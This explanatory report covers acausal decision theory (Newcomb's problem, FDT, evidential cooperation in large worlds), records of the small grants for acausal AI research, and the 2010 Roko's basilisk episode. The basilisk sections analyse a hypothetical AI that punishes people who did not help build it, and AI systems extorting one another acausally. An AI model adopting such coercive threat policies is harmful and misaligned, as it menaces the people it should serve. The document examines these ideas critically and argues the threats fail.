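# Why acausal considerations in AI strategy attracted almost no funding or action

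## What acausal considerations are and what they would ask of AI strategy

An acausal consideration is a reason for action that depends on what one's choice implies about the choices of agents one cannot physically affect. In most situations, only an act's effects matter. But suppose two agents who cannot affect each other think in much the same way and face much the same problem. Each agent's choice is then evidence about the other's. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, disagree about whether such evidence should ever count as a reason for action.

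A small number of philosophers and AI researchers have argued that acausal considerations should affect people's decisions, including AI strategy, meaning the plans of developers, governments and grantmakers for the arrival of advanced AI. An advanced AI system might control great resources, run in many copies and predict other agents far better than people can, all of which would make acausal reasoning more relevant. If these writers are right, planning for AI has to allow for cooperation with, and threats from, agents that nobody on Earth will ever meet. Yet hardly anyone has funded work on the question or acted on it. Whether that neglect is sensible depends on the argument, which starts from two puzzles about money.

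### Newcomb's problem and the near-copy

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. The predictor has been right 99% of the time. She has already set up the boxes and left, so she can no longer change the contents. Should the agent take only the opaque box, or both?

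Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose physical effects are best, which means taking both boxes. The million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking the other box adds $1,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, which means taking only the opaque box. Learning that one had taken only that box would imply a 99% chance of a million, worth $990,000 on average. Learning that one had taken both would imply a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, worth $11,000 on average.

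In *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed another view. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, yet both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. An agent who imagines her procedure giving a different answer must therefore imagine the prediction changing too. An agent following FDT takes one box, based on the same figures of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

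EDT and FDT agree about the boxes for different reasons, and the smoking lesion problem shows the difference. In this imaginary world smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them cancer. A follower of EDT in its usual form gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Some defenders of EDT argue that a careful version of their theory smokes.) A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and would be the same whatever she decided. But FDT needs a way to find out which things in the world depend on the output of a given procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for this, and they call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The answer is obvious for a predictor who has just studied the agent, but far from obvious for a civilisation beyond the edge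 of the observable universe.

The prisoner's dilemma between near-copies has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with a second player in place of the predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons identically, so each leaves with $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperation is strong evidence that the twin will cooperate too. A follower of FDT cooperates because the same decision procedure produces both choices, and both players get more if it produces "cooperate".

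Cooperating can be the better choice even when the twin is imperfect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a pair whose decisions have an 80% correlation, so that an agent who cooperates can expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.8. If an agent who defects can likewise expect the other to defect with probability 0.8, then with the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected value of $800,000 and defecting $201,000. Because the prize is so much larger than the cost of cooperating, cooperation has the higher expected value as long as the two agree more than about 50.05% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

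The general rule under EDT is short. Let p be the chance that the other agent cooperates if the first agent does, and q the chance that it cooperates if the first agent does not. Let b be the first agent's gain from the other's cooperation and c the cost of its own. Cooperating is worth p × b − c and defecting is worth q × b, so EDT recommends cooperating when

(p − q) × b > c.

If p = 0.6, q = 0.3, b = 5 and c = 1, then (p − q)b = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which exceeds c, so the agent should cooperate. But CDT holds the other agent's choice fixed, so the other is equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent does. Under CDT, cooperating therefore gains nothing and loses 1. FDT counts the gap between p and q only to the extent that it comes from a shared way of deciding.

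The rule depends on the difference between p and q, not on how likely the other agent is to cooperate. A partner with p = 0.95 and q = 0.94 is almost certain to help but gives almost no reason to help in return, while one with p = 0.3 and q = 0 gives as much reason as the partner in the example. Knowing what the other agent will do therefore weakens the argument, because p and q are then equal or nearly so.

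### Cooperation in a large universe

The gap is usually small between people on Earth, because they have better evidence about one another than their own choices. They lack that evidence about agents too far away to observe. Several mainstream cosmological models describe a vast or infinite universe, most of it forever out of reach, and such a universe probably contains a great many agents. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) concluded that we should give weight to the values of correlated agents elsewhere in a large universe, because doing so is evidence that they give weight to ours. Agents are correlated if they are similar enough that one's choice is evidence about the other's. Oesterheld called this proposal multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

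Each correlation can be weak. If our own cooperation raises each of a billion agents' chance of cooperating by one percentage point, the expected number of cooperators rises by 10 million. Agents who never consider the matter don't change that figure. The agents we help also don't have to be the ones who help us. Our decision to help is evidence about what correlated agents in general will do, and some of them may be well placed to benefit us even if we can do nothing for them.

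The gain comes from differences in what agents want. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that spending on one goal in one place tends to have diminishing returns. For example, suppose two civilisations have different goals, each has 100 units of resources, and each cares about what happens in both places. If the value of spending on a goal in either place is the square root of the amount, each scores 10 when both spend everything on their own goals. If both split their resources evenly between the two goals, each scores √50 at home and √50 abroad, about 14.1 in all. A civilisation that spent all 100 units on its own goal while the other split would score about 17.1, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. On Earth, a contract could hold both sides to the split, but these civilisations would have to rely on the correlation between their decisions.

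Correlation also has a downside that the two-player rule leaves out. Some distant agents share our goals, and if we compromise, that is evidence that they compromise too. Treutlein therefore compares what our goals gain from agents with other goals to what they lose when agents with the same goals compromise, and weights each by how common we believe those agents to be. If all the agents share our goals, there is nothing to trade. In the square-root example, the gain is 41% when each civilisation expects half of the others to hold the other goal. Even with the best division of resources, it falls to about 5% when each expects a quarter to do so and to under 1% at a tenth. The gain falls less steeply if returns diminish faster, for example if value grows with the logarithm of spending.

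The agents whose decisions correlate most closely with ours are near-copies of us, who probably share our goals. But ECL depends on agents who make decisions as we do while having different goals. Oesterheld expects many such agents to exist, since a mind with almost any goals could use the same decision theory, but he grants that nobody can settle this without an agreed account of how decisions correlate. Someone can therefore accept EDT, believe the universe is vast, and still think ECL has very few practical implications.

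### Trade and threats without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each party predicts what the other wants and provides it, without contact. It relies on prediction, whereas ECL relies on similarity. According to the entry *acausal trade* on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, the partners need not resemble each other or even know that the other exists, so long as each can assign some probability to a suitable partner existing and predict how it would act. For example, an agent that values time above all may find itself somewhere rich in space, where it can do little for itself but a great deal for an agent that values space. If the other agent may be in the opposite position, each does better by serving the other. The standard argument against taking the benefit and giving nothing in return is that a partner good enough to trade with would have predicted this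 and withheld its side. Mutual prediction can also lead to an endless loop, because what each party will do depends on what the other will do. Computer programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes escape this loop. Oesterheld observes that writers mostly discuss acausal trade as something for superintelligent AI systems, and he recommends that humans use the simpler reasoning from similarity.

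An acausal threat works only because its target predicts it, with no message sent. The threatener adopts a policy of harming those who do not comply, and the target complies after working out that somebody might have such a policy. Ellsberg's lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) points out that carrying out even an ordinary threat is usually irrational or bad for the threatener, who therefore has to make the threat plausible to the victim. A threatener who cannot send a message cannot do that, and must count on the target to imagine the threat and believe it unaided. Threatening an agent who will foreseeably refuse gains nothing, so being predictably willing to give in makes a target worse off, whereas a trader benefits from being predictably willing to deal. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT resist extortion. This would protect only agents who really would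 refuse, and only against threateners who predict them correctly. Treutlein notes that threats might also affect ECL, although nobody in it issues one. The terms of a compromise depend on what each side would do without it, and a side could choose that fallback to get better terms.

### What the argument would ask of AI strategy

Those who take these ideas seriously have proposed several kinds of action. One is research into how far decisions correlate, what distant agents are likely to value and what anyone here could do about it. Another is work on how AI systems reason about decisions, aimed at ensuring that an advanced system can recognise a worthwhile compromise with agents it will never meet and find the terms itself. A third is to give weight to other agents' values by steering the future, including the goals of AI systems, towards things that many kinds of agent probably want, even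 though this would satisfy our own preferences less fully. Oesterheld discusses all of these. The *Overview* of the field from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering in the future, includes a later list of implications by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could backfire by making other risks from advanced AI worse.

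### A test for the explanations

Six explanations for the neglect are worth considering: the ideas are dangerous to spread, the underlying decision theory is disputed, the argument depends on tiny probabilities, it gives no practical guidance, later people or AI systems will handle it better, and funding the work would damage a funder's reputation. Whether each reason is a good argument is separate from whether it influenced anyone's decisions, so the three questions below help to distinguish the two. They are a working test and don't come from the literature.

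1. Did anyone with money or staff act on this reason?
2. Does it apply equally to comparable causes that received funding?
3. Does it justify no work, a little work, or a different kind of work?

Answering yes to question 1 requires a record, such as a closed programme or a refused grant, along with the reason given by those responsible. An objection raised only in later discussion may be correct, but it doesn't explain what funders did. Question 2 checks for selective doubt. If a funder rejected acausal work as too speculative while funding other work that was just as speculative, some other factor must also have influenced the decision. Question 3 is needed because people often conclude too much from a sound objection. Worry about spreading an idea is a reason against publishing it, but still allows private study. Doubt about whether any finding would change a decision may justify having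 one researcher instead of ten.

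## How much money and staff the subject has received

Donors have openly labelled very few grants as support for acausal research. The traceable ones total about $109,000 since 2018, and nearly three-quarters of that went to a single project in 2025 and 2026. Some researchers have also worked on the subject while being paid for other jobs, so the full cost is higher.

### The 2025 appeal

In 2025 Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper asked for donations on Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform that mostly supports AI safety. Oesterheld, who wrote the 2017 paper on ECL, had been assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University since it opened in 2022. Cooper had done research at the Center on Long-Term Risk before joining the same lab. Nguyen had managed the Center's summer research fellowship and now worked for the Polaris Research Institute.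 The three had recently published a set of questions that test how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's.

The team wanted to find ways to make AI systems reason better about decisions and to persuade AI companies to adopt these methods. It considered the work too urgent to leave to later researchers with AI assistants. The money would pay at least Cooper's salary, along with computing, travel, equipment and perhaps some events. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would house this part of the project. The team set a low funding minimum because it was also applying for money elsewhere. As far as its members knew, nobody else was working on the problem even close to full-time.

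Manifund gives selected people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 or more to donate to projects they choose. Three regrantors supplied all but $50 of the $80,050 total. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $30,000 each from Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla in June 2025, $10,000 from Ryan Kidd in July, and another $10,000 from Larsen in January 2026.

The team did not use the money for about a year. Nguyen attributed the delay to logistics in a progress update around January 2026 and said the team still planned to spend the money on Cooper's salary. She wrote that the promise of money had already helped by making budgeting easier and encouraging the team to plan a move to the San Francisco Bay Area. She expected to know within four or five months whether the team would need a lot more support or none. The whole $80,050 left the project's account around June 2026, about when Nguyen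 filed her final report.

By then the team had moved much of its effort to the broader problem of measuring and improving language models' conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions that have no answer key, such as those in philosophy. Nguyen said the team did this because it hoped to use AI assistants for acausal research and needed assistants that were good at such reasoning. She also expected the work to help other parts of AI safety, and reported interest from the AI company Anthropic. Even the largest grant for acausal work therefore went to a project with other uses. Of the six posts on Nguyen's LessWrong profile between the appeal and September 2026, four are about conceptual reasoning and one is about decision theory. The team had also drafted 10 to 15 posts introducing acausal research to newcomers.

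### Why Larsen gave, and why he hesitated

Larsen's public comments on Manifund are the best evidence of how a sympathetic donor weighed the case. He had asked several people he trusted about the team and heard only praise. His main worry was that acausal interactions are extremely hard to think about, which made zero progress somewhat likely. He was also unsure whether even successful research would do more good than harm. He donated because he wanted some people working on the subject and trusted these three to handle the risks. In January 2026, after finding that fewer people had donated than he had expected, he gave the rest of his budget.

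Larsen treated these doubts as reasons to keep the work small and leave it to careful people, but he still funded it. His second donation shows that he thought the project had too little money even by his own cautious standard.

As a further reason, Larsen first wrote that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, did not fund this type of work. He later corrected this, saying that the limit applied only to money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's main source of funds. Open Philanthropy could still recommend such grants to its other donors. Larsen thought his argument still held because the remaining pool of money was much smaller. He knew AI safety grantmaking well, having helped to write a report for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future. However, his comment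 is one donor's account and cites no particular refusal.

### Grants for acausal work and grants for its neighbours

The other traceable grants came from the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund for outside researchers. The center's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, and only two of the descriptions mention acausal interactions. Several other grants paid for research or study in related areas, and the table separates these from the grants made explicitly for acausal work.

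| Year | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Explicitly acausal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Daniel Kokotajlo | $27,450 | A year free of teaching, mainly to study acausal interactions between AI systems | Yes |
| 2025–26 | Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper | $80,050 | The Manifund project | Yes |
| 2026 | Tim Parker | £1,200 | Research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents | Yes |
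| 2019 | Arif Ahmed | $81,503 | A year free of teaching to research EDT | No |
| 2020–22 | Johannes Treutlein | $144,579 | A master's degree in computer science | No |
| 2021 | Caspar Oesterheld | $100,000 | Support during a doctorate in computer science | No |
| 2023–24 | Sylvester Kollin | £42,180 | Research on decision-making, then a master's degree in philosophy of science | No |

Ahmed's grant is the strongest candidate to move into the first group. Ahmed, a philosopher at Cambridge, planned to write a book on EDT, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund managers justified the grant partly by citing the section on acausal reasoning in the Center's research agenda. Adding it would raise the explicit total to about $190,000. Treutlein's grant is a weaker candidate. The managers praised his research on decision theory, but the grant funded a degree focused on training several AI systems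 together. Even if every grant in the table counted in full, the total would be just under $500,000 over almost eight years.

Salaries probably paid for more acausal research than grants did. The team said in its appeal that Oesterheld and Cooper had for years set their own research priorities and pursued questions raised by acausal interactions. Carnegie Mellon employed both of them at a laboratory for cooperative AI, so it paid for some of this work even though the laboratory had a wider purpose. There is no public record of how much time they, or Nguyen at Polaris, spent on acausal questions.

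The Center on Long-Term Risk has also employed people to think about the subject, but its accounts cover all its work. It spent £2.36 million in 2024, according to the *Financial history* kept by the Charity Commission for England and Wales. Its *Budget* for that year allowed between £1.26 million and £1.70 million for employees, with no separate line for acausal work.

Only a small part of the $400,000 that the Center on Long-Term Risk sought for expansion in December 2025 would have gone to acausal work. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) budgets the money for one to three researchers studying the characters that language models adopt, another researcher to work out when it is safe to act on the Center's ideas, a community coordinator, and computing. One of the coordinator's three listed tasks was coordinating researchers on acausal safety. During 2025 the Center's staff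 had also written up earlier internal work on how AI systems might avoid serious mistakes in acausal trade.

Money from large funders reached the subject in this indirect way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Open Philanthropy among its institutional donors, alongside Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* records $200,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and does not mention acausal research. A donor to the Center might have valued that research, tolerated it or never noticed it, so counting such gifts as acausal funding would greatly overstate the subject's support.

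### The total beside the rest of AI safety

Spending on AI safety was in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year in 2025, according to Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the platform. His figure is a rough order of magnitude. The $80,050 is less than 0.1% of even $100 million, the low end of that range. The comparison is a little unfair, because the larger figure includes salaries and the smaller one mostly doesn't. But if all three members of the team had worked on acausal questions full-time at a cost of $250,000 each, the total of $750,000 would still be under 1% of $100 million.

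A single AI safety grant can be far larger than everything in the table. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million to the research organisation Resolution. That is 2,000 times what the Manifund appeal raised.

Among Manifund's regrantors, however, acausal research did fairly well. In a funding cycle that ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, the appeal ranked seventh and received about 4% of the $2.0 million they gave away. Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle superintelligent AI, ranked first with $365,000 from five regrantors. The regrantors also gave $100,000 to a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI and $70,000 to a fellowship for bloggers.

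Much of Forethought's work is also speculative. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for work on subjects that included AI-assisted coups, digital rights and space governance. Forethought's research doesn't depend on a disputed decision theory, which may be a fair reason to prefer it. But a funder who supported Forethought could not consistently reject acausal research merely because it concerns a strange and distant future.

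The difference between 4% on Manifund and less than 1% across the field suggests that large institutions neglected the subject most. A regrantor can spend $30,000 on her own judgment, without persuading a committee or defending the choice to a foundation's board. But three people are too few to prove this, and all three gave to the same well-regarded team.

### Private grants and refused applications

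Public lists leave out some grants. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid since January 2022. Fifty-two of the recipients asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. Nobody outside the fund can tell whether any of that money supported acausal research.

Other grants may never have been listed publicly. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report describes 27 grants worth $1.65 million, none of them for acausal work. In the same round, the fund passed two more grants, worth $120,000, to private donors, an option for applicants who can't accept public reporting. Researchers who worry that their subject is dangerous to discuss would have reason to ask for this, so acausal work could be more common among private grants than among public ones. But even if the true total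 were ten times the traceable one, it would be only about $1.1 million in almost eight years.

The lack of information about refused applications is a more serious gap. Bergal and colleagues put the fund's acceptance rate at 37.4%, counting the applications that it rejected without full review. The rejected applications may have included proposals for acausal research, and the reasons for turning them down would be better evidence about the neglect than any list of grants. Without those reasons, it is hard to tell whether funders rejected such proposals or never received any.

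### Were there enough researchers to fund?

Funding may have been low because few people could do the work and few of them asked for money. If so, the low total can be explained without citing the danger of the ideas, disputes over the theories or nervousness among foundations.

There is good evidence that researchers were scarce. When the Center on Long-Term Risk supported Kokotajlo in 2018, its fund managers called the area neglected because only a handful of people had done scholarly work on it. Seven years later, the team behind the Manifund appeal knew of nobody else working on it close to full-time. The same few people also appear in different roles. Oesterheld and Treutlein wrote two of the main papers on ECL and received two of the largest grants in the table. Nguyen and Cooper were two of the four managers of the CLR Fund when it supported Oesterheld's doctorate. The $80,050 went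 unused for a year, which suggests that money was not always the Manifund team's most pressing problem.

But some of the scarcity came from a lack of money. Kokotajlo already wanted to study acausal interactions, and the fund expected its $27,450 to double the hours he could spend on research. Cooper was available in 2025 and needed a salary. Larsen was disappointed by how few donors gave to an existing team that had published work and had asked for money. The Center on Long-Term Risk cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and some of its staff took voluntary pay cuts.

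Funders elsewhere in AI safety treated a lack of researchers as a reason to spend. In its 2021 round the Long-Term Future Fund gave $250,000 to one doctoral student who planned to work on AI safety, and up to $200,000 to a new university laboratory, partly in the hope of drawing more people into the field. It also gave $80,000, almost exactly what the Manifund appeal raised, for a method of making progress in fields too young to have a settled theory. Acausal research also needed training and early exploration, and a funder who considered the subject important could have paid for both.

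The shortage therefore explains why even an enthusiastic donor could not have spent tens of millions of dollars on acausal research at short notice, but not why so few donors tried to build up the field over eight years. The CLR Fund came closest. Anyone could apply, and its managers already took the subject seriously, but it made only two explicit grants. Hardly anyone may have applied. But the fund offered help with a year of research or a degree, and a young philosopher deciding whether to specialise in acausal trade would also have wanted to know who would pay for the years after that.

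## The forum post deleted in 2010 and the fear of dangerous ideas

Fear that the ideas themselves might do harm may be one reason so few people took up acausal research. This fear became widely known through a July 2010 post on LessWrong, in which a user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had not helped to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site and later co-wrote the paper on FDT, deleted the post. People now call the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it supposedly put a person in danger.

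### What Roko argued

Roko combined Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, with his proposed goal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition. This goal is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. About 150,000 people die every day, so a powerful AI with this goal would have reason to wish that people had built it sooner. It could not send a message into the past, but people in the past could try to predict what it would do. If they expected it to punish anyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all of their disposable income to reduce them, they might give more. Roko suggested that the AI might adopt this policy for that reason, and that it would mainly target people who had thought about the argument, because they were best able to predict it.

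The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Roko's basilisk* explains the mechanism with two agents. Alice lives before Bob but has read his source code. The code makes Bob reward her if she leaves him a large sum of money and punish her if she doesn't, so she seems to have a reason to pay before he exists. If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat is empty, because he would see that punishing Alice cannot change what she left him, and she would know this from his code. But if he follows timeless decision theory, he may treat his policy and her prediction of it as linked, as two near-copies do with their choices in the prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning that allows agents to cooperate without contact therefore seemed to allow blackmail too.

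Yudkowsky replied on 24 July, according to the references in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article on the episode. He called Roko an idiot and wrote in capital letters that such an AI has a motive to carry out its threat only if people think about it in enough detail. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic, a ban that lasted for years. In November 2014, after the web comic *xkcd* joked about the basilisk, LessWrong users discussed the joke in the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. Yudkowsky let the thread stand but wrote there that the official policy was still to "go talk about it somewhere else". According to a later post on the site, the ban was over, though moderators might still remove poor discussions.

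### What the popular versions get wrong

Roko meant his argument as an objection to Yudkowsky's plans. The AI in those plans was supposed to be benevolent, and Roko offered its threats as a reason never to build it. When a commenter said that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks and no donations, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. Many retellings instead describe the argument as a device for raising money and say that LessWrong's users believed it.

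Most users rejected the argument at the time, and later readers mostly did too. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers, 72% of the 1,469 people who answered the question said the argument was incorrect, 23% said it was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions did not apply, and 5% said it was correct without that reservation. The respondents chose to take part, so these shares are rough.

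One press report repeated a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. The rumour probably came from Roko's own remark that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had been severely worried and had terrible nightmares. Such distress seems to have been uncommon. Of the 1,518 people who said in the survey how long they had ever worried about the basilisk, 47% said never and 6% said a day or longer.

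Yudkowsky's own view is harder to establish. In August 2014 he wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, and that he had deleted the post because some unknown variant might work and readers had nothing to gain from seeing it. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, quotes him as putting the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping at about zero. But he was more alarmed in his 2010 comment. He warned that Roko had potentially given superintelligent systems a stronger motive to do extremely evil things, although he also doubted that anyone knew enough for the threat to work. The two accounts are consistent if he feared other versions of the idea and not Roko's. Either way, he saw some danger, so it would be wrong to say that nobody at LessWrong ever did.

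### Why the threat fails

A short inequality brings out the main objections. Let g be the AI's gain when a person complies, and k the cost of punishing someone who doesn't. Let r be the chance that the person complies if the AI really would punish, and s the chance that she complies if it wouldn't. A policy of punishing is worthwhile only if

(r − s) × g > (1 − r) × k.

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not punish people for failing to help create it, because by the time it exists they have already helped or not, and punishing them would only leave it worse off. Yudkowsky considered this the most obvious obstacle to such a threat, but not a decisive one, because his own decision theory rejects the same reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma.

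Yudkowsky's main objection in 2014 was that people cannot inspect an AI that does not exist yet, so they cannot tell one that would punish them from one that would only benefit from their believing it would. The AI would do much better if people believed the threat and it never carried it out. If a person's decision doesn't depend on what the AI will really do, r equals s and the left side of the inequality is zero. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a victim even by trying. A slight dependence would not be enough either. Suppose a real willingness to punish raised compliance from 1% to 2%, and the AI gained ten times as much from each person who complied as it lost by carrying out one punishment. If one punishment counts as a loss of 1, the policy would gain the AI 0.1 and lose it 0.98 for each person threatened.

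Refusing every threat also works, because r and s are then both zero. Yudkowsky had already recommended this in his angry 2010 comment, where he said the obvious policy was to accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. The designers could also defend themselves by building a different design if they expected the first one to torture people.

Another objection is that there are endlessly many possible AI systems, and one of them might reward exactly the people whom Roko's AI would punish. A user raised this point in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. It resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. This objection is weaker than the others because humans will build any AI that comes to exist, which makes some goals more likely than others, so the opposing incentives need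 not cancel out.

### What remains of the worry

The objections are strong for people, who know almost nothing about any particular future AI, but weaker for two advanced AI systems that can examine each other's code. Suppose such a system gives in half the time to a threatener that would punish it, and never to one that wouldn't. With the same numbers as before, a threatener that would punish it would gain 5 on average and lose only 0.5.

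If people firmly refused to give in, the threatener would gain nothing from the threat, but the threatener can be firm too. In the *xkcd* thread, one user argued that an AI might commit itself to punishing people before it learned whether they would refuse. It would lose something by punishing each person who refused, but might make up for this with what it gained from those who gave in. Another user replied that if people refuse, nobody builds such an AI. But people might build it for unrelated reasons, and it might work out its policy afterwards. If one side commits to refusing and the other to punishing before either learns what the other has done, the threatener carries out the punishment and both are worse off.

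Yudkowsky has suggested a partial answer, using a game in which two players split $10. The first player demands $6 and will leave both with nothing if the second refuses. If the second player thinks $5 is fair, she can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so the threat gains him nothing over a fair offer. But both players get nothing about one time in six, and the method relies on a prior idea of what is fair. According to the Alignment Forum entry, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, nor has anyone shown that theories like FDT give in to blackmail.

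The 2025 Manifund appeal still warned that even if humanity builds AI that shares its goals, it could lose all its resources by handling acausal interactions badly. This worry is about how AI systems will reason, so reading or avoiding a forum post does not change the danger.

### The case for keeping quiet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a dangerous weapon. A mistaken argument is not an information hazard, even if it gives people nightmares. Yudkowsky's case for secrecy therefore depended on the chance that somebody would repair Roko's argument. Since he saw no benefit to readers, even a small chance of harm was enough for him to delete the post. In 2014 he was reluctant even to explain why the argument failed, because a clever reader could learn from the explanation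 which obstacle to remove. He said there were other obstacles he would not discuss.

Caution also makes sense when many people hold the same secret. Suppose ten researchers independently decide whether to publish a dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, is a good reason to consult others before publishing.

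The case for secrecy is weakest where it assumes that nobody benefits from discussion. That assumption is plausible for a frightening story about torture, but not for acausal research as a whole. Someone who finds a flaw in a proposed AI design has to tell the people who might build it, and Roko believed he had found one. Secrecy also hides the objections from people the argument has already frightened.

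In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who had proved some theorems relevant to acausal trade, wrote that he did not believe the subject contained any powerful information hazard that would survive clear and careful reasoning. A few people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had damaged the mental health of someone they knew. He blamed the way writers had presented the subject, with too much attention to the worst possible trades.

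Critch asked his readers to consider a whole population of civilisations instead of a single blackmailer. These civilisations could reach agreement without simulating one another, because each could write out an argument about what the others would do. A result in logic called Payor's lemma shows how such arguments can avoid an endless loop. Suppose a group will cooperate if it can prove the statement "if our cooperation is provable, we cooperate". A six-line proof then shows that the group does cooperate. A civilisation could use similar reasoning to work out which norms most others would accept, and join them in refusing harmful kinds of trade. Critch expected these norms to be familiar ones, such as asking for consent before entering someone else's territory, and he called the idea acausal normalcy.

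Wei Dai, who had developed another decision theory related to FDT, asked why civilisations would agree on norms instead of merging their goals into one. He also thought that many of the participants might be AI systems misaligned with their makers' values, which would make the outcome even harder to predict. Critch answered that a merger also needs rules, since one party could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share. Another commenter asked whether Critch had consulted other researchers before publishing and considered the unilateralist's curse.

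Critch's essay gives anxious readers good reason to stop dwelling on a lone blackmailer, but it does not prove that acausal threats fail. Payor's lemma shows how agents can come to cooperate, not whether threats work. Critch's claim also covers only those who reason carefully, and he doubted that AI systems would automatically discover and obey the norms he described.

### How much the fear held back

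Some caution remains in the field. The Manifund team planned little public communication and offered its paper on the urgency of the work only to people who asked for it. It also listed a possible project to stop AI systems from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions, for example by designing a policy for how they should answer users' questions. But the team said it was keeping a low profile because the work was esoteric, which sounds more like concern about how outsiders would react than fear of the ideas. The team later drafted introductory posts, which supports this reading.

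By the three-question test, fear that the ideas were dangerous explains little of the lack of funding. Yudkowsky did act on this fear, but as a forum moderator. No public record shows a funder refusing a grant or an organisation closing a programme because acausal ideas were too dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk took threats between AI systems very seriously and still paid for research on acausal interactions, and Thomas Larsen gave money even though he worried that the work might do harm.

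Funders don't usually abandon a field because some of its information is dangerous. They fund work on preventing engineered pandemics, where some findings could help an attacker, and they try to control what researchers publish. The same approach would suit acausal research. A funder worried about hazards could support a few careful people, ask them to consult one another before publishing, and keep the grant private if necessary.

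Secrecy makes the work harder to judge. A donor can ask for the paper on urgency, but outside critics cannot point out its mistakes to other donors. Yudkowsky's undisclosed obstacles are even harder to assess, since nobody else can check whether they exist or would work. Outsiders can hardly tell a group with important private results from one with none.

The 2010 ban also failed to stop the argument from spreading. Because the ban kept LessWrong's users from explaining what they thought of the argument, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years, and its editors took the deletion as a sign that the users believed it. *Slate* published a long article on the basilisk in 2014. Of those who said in the 2016 survey where they had read the argument, only about 20% named Roko's post, and almost as many named RationalWiki. Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake",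 according to *Roko's basilisk*.

The ban very probably made the argument more famous, though nobody can say by how much. Successful censorship goes unnoticed, so the known failures are a biased sample of attempts at censorship. One LessWrong commenter cited a technology forum on Reddit, where a program removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. The trouble in 2010 came largely from deleting the post so publicly. In his paper on information hazards, which the Alignment Forum entry quotes, Bostrom advises that in many cases "the best response is no response".

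Whether the fear kept researchers away is harder to establish, because people who never started left no papers or applications. The fear did not stop everyone. LessWrong's users went on discussing decision theory during the ban, Oesterheld published his long paper on ECL in 2017, and Critch's essay appeared on the site that had deleted Roko's post. LessWrong's editors chose the essay as recommended reading. A newcomer may still have had trouble finding a plain introduction to the research, and may have come across the basilisk first.

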